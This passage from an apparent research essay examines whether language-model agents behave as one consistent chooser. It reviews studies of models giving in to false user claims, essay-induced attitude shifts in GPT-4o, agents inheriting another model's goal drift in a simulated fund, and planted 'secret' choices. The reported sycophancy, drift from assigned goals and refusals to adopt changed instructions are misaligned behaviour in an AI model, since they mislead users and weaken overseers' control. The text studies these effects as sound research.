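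Four of the fifteen models accepted the false claim significantly more often when the reasons were removed from their first answer, leaving only a letter. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model showed the opposite pattern, and six nearly always rejected the claim either way. Models were also more likely to accept it if their original preference was weak. So some models are much more likely to stick to an earlier choice when they can see their written reasons for it than when they can see only the choice.

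The models' preferences may not have changed, since a model may accept a false claim to avoid contradicting the user. When Wu described the models' choices correctly but pressed the models to change them, the median model of the thirteen gave in 91.4% of the time.

### An essay and an offer of choice

People who write an essay against their own opinion often move towards the position they defended, and they usually move further if they believe they chose to write it. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, looked for the same pattern in GPT-4o. In their larger study, with 900 runs, the model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay, and then rated him as a leader. In some runs the researchers ordered it to write a particular essay, and in others they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. Before the ratings,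 they told it to ignore the essay and give its true opinion.

The table shows how far the ratings differed from those after a control essay, in standard deviations.

| Essay | Ordered | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

Offering GPT-4o a choice increased the shift in both directions. Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a functional counterpart of a human self. They considered a simpler explanation, a "context window effect" in which a model that has just written something positive tends to continue in the same way. They argue that this effect shouldn't depend on whether the model had a choice. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the essays, and differences in quality didn't explain the result.

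However, about three-quarters of the shift occurred even when no choice was offered, so most of it may be a context window effect. The remaining quarter is disputed. *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, a commentary by Cummins and colleagues, objects that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can have extreme effects on a model's answers without anything like a self being involved. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny that they treated the model as human and offer new data against the critics' evidence.

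The critics have a point, because the two kinds of prompt differ in wording as well as in whether they offer a choice, and the wording stays in the context when GPT-4o rates Putin. An experimenter could separate the two by presenting the same essay as the model's free choice in one group of runs, as an order the model had followed in another, and as another model's work in a third. If the ratings were the same in all three groups, the essay's effect would not depend on its authorship.

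If authorship mattered, the first reading would be a natural explanation, because on that reading writing the essay would have changed the model's attitude. The third reading would fit less well, because a later chooser that treated the essay as a colleague's argument would have no obvious reason to consider whether the colleague had volunteered to write it.

### Taking over another model's episode

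Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma its own answers and said they were another model's. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) did roughly the reverse by giving models another model's history to continue. They used the simulated investment fund from Arike and colleagues' experiments on goal drift, where they assigned the agent the goal of making a profit and sent it messages pressing it to care about the environment. On their own, the newer models they tested hardly drifted in 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then gave these models the history of an episode in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and let them continue for 10 steps.

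Their measure of drift is

$$\text{drift} = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{S - M}{T},$$

where $S$ is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, $M$ the money in stocks that don't, and $T$ the total budget. An agent with 70% of its budget in suitable stocks and 30% in the others scores 0.3. An agent that buys nothing scores 0.5, while Arike and colleagues' measure gives it the maximum, so the new measure is less likely to confuse inaction with a new goal.

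Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued GPT-4o mini's drift and generally increased it. Models that reasoned first did better, but even with reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often identified the right goal and failed to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to pursuing profit. In a second environment, where agents had to set the order of patients in an emergency room, most models recovered fully. Menon and colleagues suspect this was because the task was simpler.

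The experimenters also tested models on their own histories. They had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its standing instructions to prioritize low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models adopted it at once, and so did Sonnet 4.5, usually, when it reasoned. So Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning followed another model's bad example but readily abandoned its own earlier practice when its instructions changed.

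These results, together with Kumaran and colleagues' attribution test, suggest that whether a history looks like the model's own matters more than whether the same weights produced it.

| Source of the history | Presented as the model's own | Presented as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Gemma keeps its answers; some models keep an old goal | Gemma no longer keeps the answers |
| Different weights | Several models take over the drift | Neither study tests this |

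The comparison is loose because one study asked about latitudes and the other had agents trade stocks. The newer models also inherited GPT-4o mini's portfolio and kept receiving messages that pressed them to drift. To test the missing condition, an experimenter could repeat the takeover and tell the new model who had made the earlier trades. If it then went back to pursuing profit, its drift would have depended on treating those trades as its own.

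When Qwen3-235B took over GPT-4o mini's episode, the log didn't show the change of direction that a tester might look for, even though a different model was now making the decisions. A log's consistency is therefore weak evidence that only one chooser produced it.

### Plans that nobody has written down

The fourth intervention is to ask the agent for its plan at the start. This should separate the second reading from the other two, because an agent with a single ranking of options and histories would endorse at the start what it does later. The tester should ask both what the agent will do and what it wants to happen, since a naive chooser gets the prediction wrong, but a sophisticated one correctly predicts that it will pay \$5 extra to stick with its first pick, even though it would prefer not to.

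An agent may have no particular plan before somebody asks. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. Every run had the same transcript at that point, so the model was in the same state each time, and no run could contain a secret choice that another lacked. When the researchers instead wrote a choice into the context and labelled it secret, the model gave that choice about 99.9% of its answer probability. Once a run had produced its own choice, the model's later preference followed it in about 99% of branches.

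Asking an agent about its plan can therefore create the plan. A tester can avoid this by asking in separate copies of the episode, but can then compare only frequencies. Suppose 60 of 100 copies say they will recommend A, and 60 of 100 other copies do recommend it. If the tester paired the copies at random, plan and action would disagree in about 48% of pairs. That wouldn't be evidence of time inconsistency, because no copy abandoned a plan of its own. It would be evidence if the two frequencies differed, for example if 90 copies said they would recommend A and only 60 of the others did.

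Asking the model afterwards is worse, because once it has picked B, it can give a convincing reason that played no part in the choice. If a model reasons before it acts, its reasoning may contain a plan, and a tester who can read that reasoning doesn't need to ask.

### Every branch of an episode

A log shows only one path through an episode. In the hosting log, the agent made six choices, each between two options. A tester who reran the agent after every possible sequence of earlier choices would see $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63$ decisions.

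Ray and Zhou (2001), in *Game theory via revealed preferences*, consider games in which the players move in a known order and know the structure of the game. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for the outcomes to fit a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which specifies choices even at points that play never reaches. Economists look for this kind of equilibrium among a person's successive selves. Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out that the result requires outcomes from every part of the game, which in effect means observing choices that an ordinary record lacks. Such data are hard to collect from people, but with a language model, the tester can make the first move and let the model respond at the next step.

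In the earlier example, an agent's opening step chooses an account with A or B, and its signing step then chooses a contract. The opening step might pick B when A sells both monthly and yearly contracts, but pick A when A sells only yearly ones. A sophisticated pair could make these choices if the opening step preferred A with a yearly contract to every other option but expected the signing step to choose monthly.

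The tester can check this by opening an account with A and rerunning the signing step with both contracts available. The explanation survives if the agent signs the monthly contract but fails if it signs the yearly one, because in that case the opening step could have got the outcome it liked best by choosing A.

Ray and Snyder's *Observable Implications of Nash and Subgame-Perfect Behavior in Extensive Games* gives conditions that separate such failures into two kinds. Some records fit no equilibrium. Others fit a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player does as well as it can given the others' strategies, though those strategies may include moves that a player wouldn't make if the occasion arose. The failed contract example fits a Nash equilibrium because choosing B makes sense if the signing step would choose monthly. The rerun shows that it wouldn't, so the opening step acted on a mistaken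 forecast. The two steps had no conflict over which contract to sign.

Reruns can also show whether the first move caused a later change in preference. Suppose the agent must later choose a backup service, and every service works equally well with A and B. At the start, it would have chosen service X. If it now chooses Y whichever account the tester opened, the account didn't cause the change. The cause may be the length of the context or information about the time, which would suit a sequence of selves like Strotz's. If it chooses X after an account with A and Y after an account with B, its preferences depend on what it did earlier, as the first reading allows.

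### What can spoil these experiments

Hidden reasoning is the most obvious problem, because a tester can hide or change a pick while an encrypted argument for it remains. Wu's result for DeepSeek-R1 suggests that such arguments can matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues could not insert text into the hidden reasoning of some commercial models, so they put imitation reasoning in the visible answer. Their results for those models may not show what changing the real reasoning would do.

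Random sampling also makes small effects hard to detect. If an agent picks A in 50% of runs without a record and 60% with one, a tester needs about 385 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Kumaran and colleagues asked 2,000 questions, each only once per condition. That is enough to make their averages reliable, but not to identify which individual answers the record affected.

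The altered contexts can also look strange to the model. When Kumaran and colleagues hid an answer from Gemma, they told it that "xx" had replaced the answer, which might itself have prompted Gemma to reconsider. Wang and colleagues found that the software they used to reload some GPT-5.2 transcripts had inserted hidden formatting tags. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags when it judged who had written the messages, and removing them substantially changed how often models denied writing the text.

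Even an accurate record can affect a model differently depending on its format. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had two older models choose between the same two options 100 times and told them the payoffs after each choice. In one task, option B never paid less than option A. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose B in 96% of trials when every prompt listed all the earlier rounds, but in 67% when the history appeared only as earlier messages in the conversation. If a tester moves a choice from the conversation into a report about "another model", any change in the model's behavior may therefore come from the format.

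The most natural method is to rerun a step until the model makes the other choice, and then continue from there. The experimenter doesn't have to forge anything, but the reasoning changes along with the choice. The method is also slow when preferences are strong, because an agent that picks A 99% of the time will pick B only about once in a hundred reruns.
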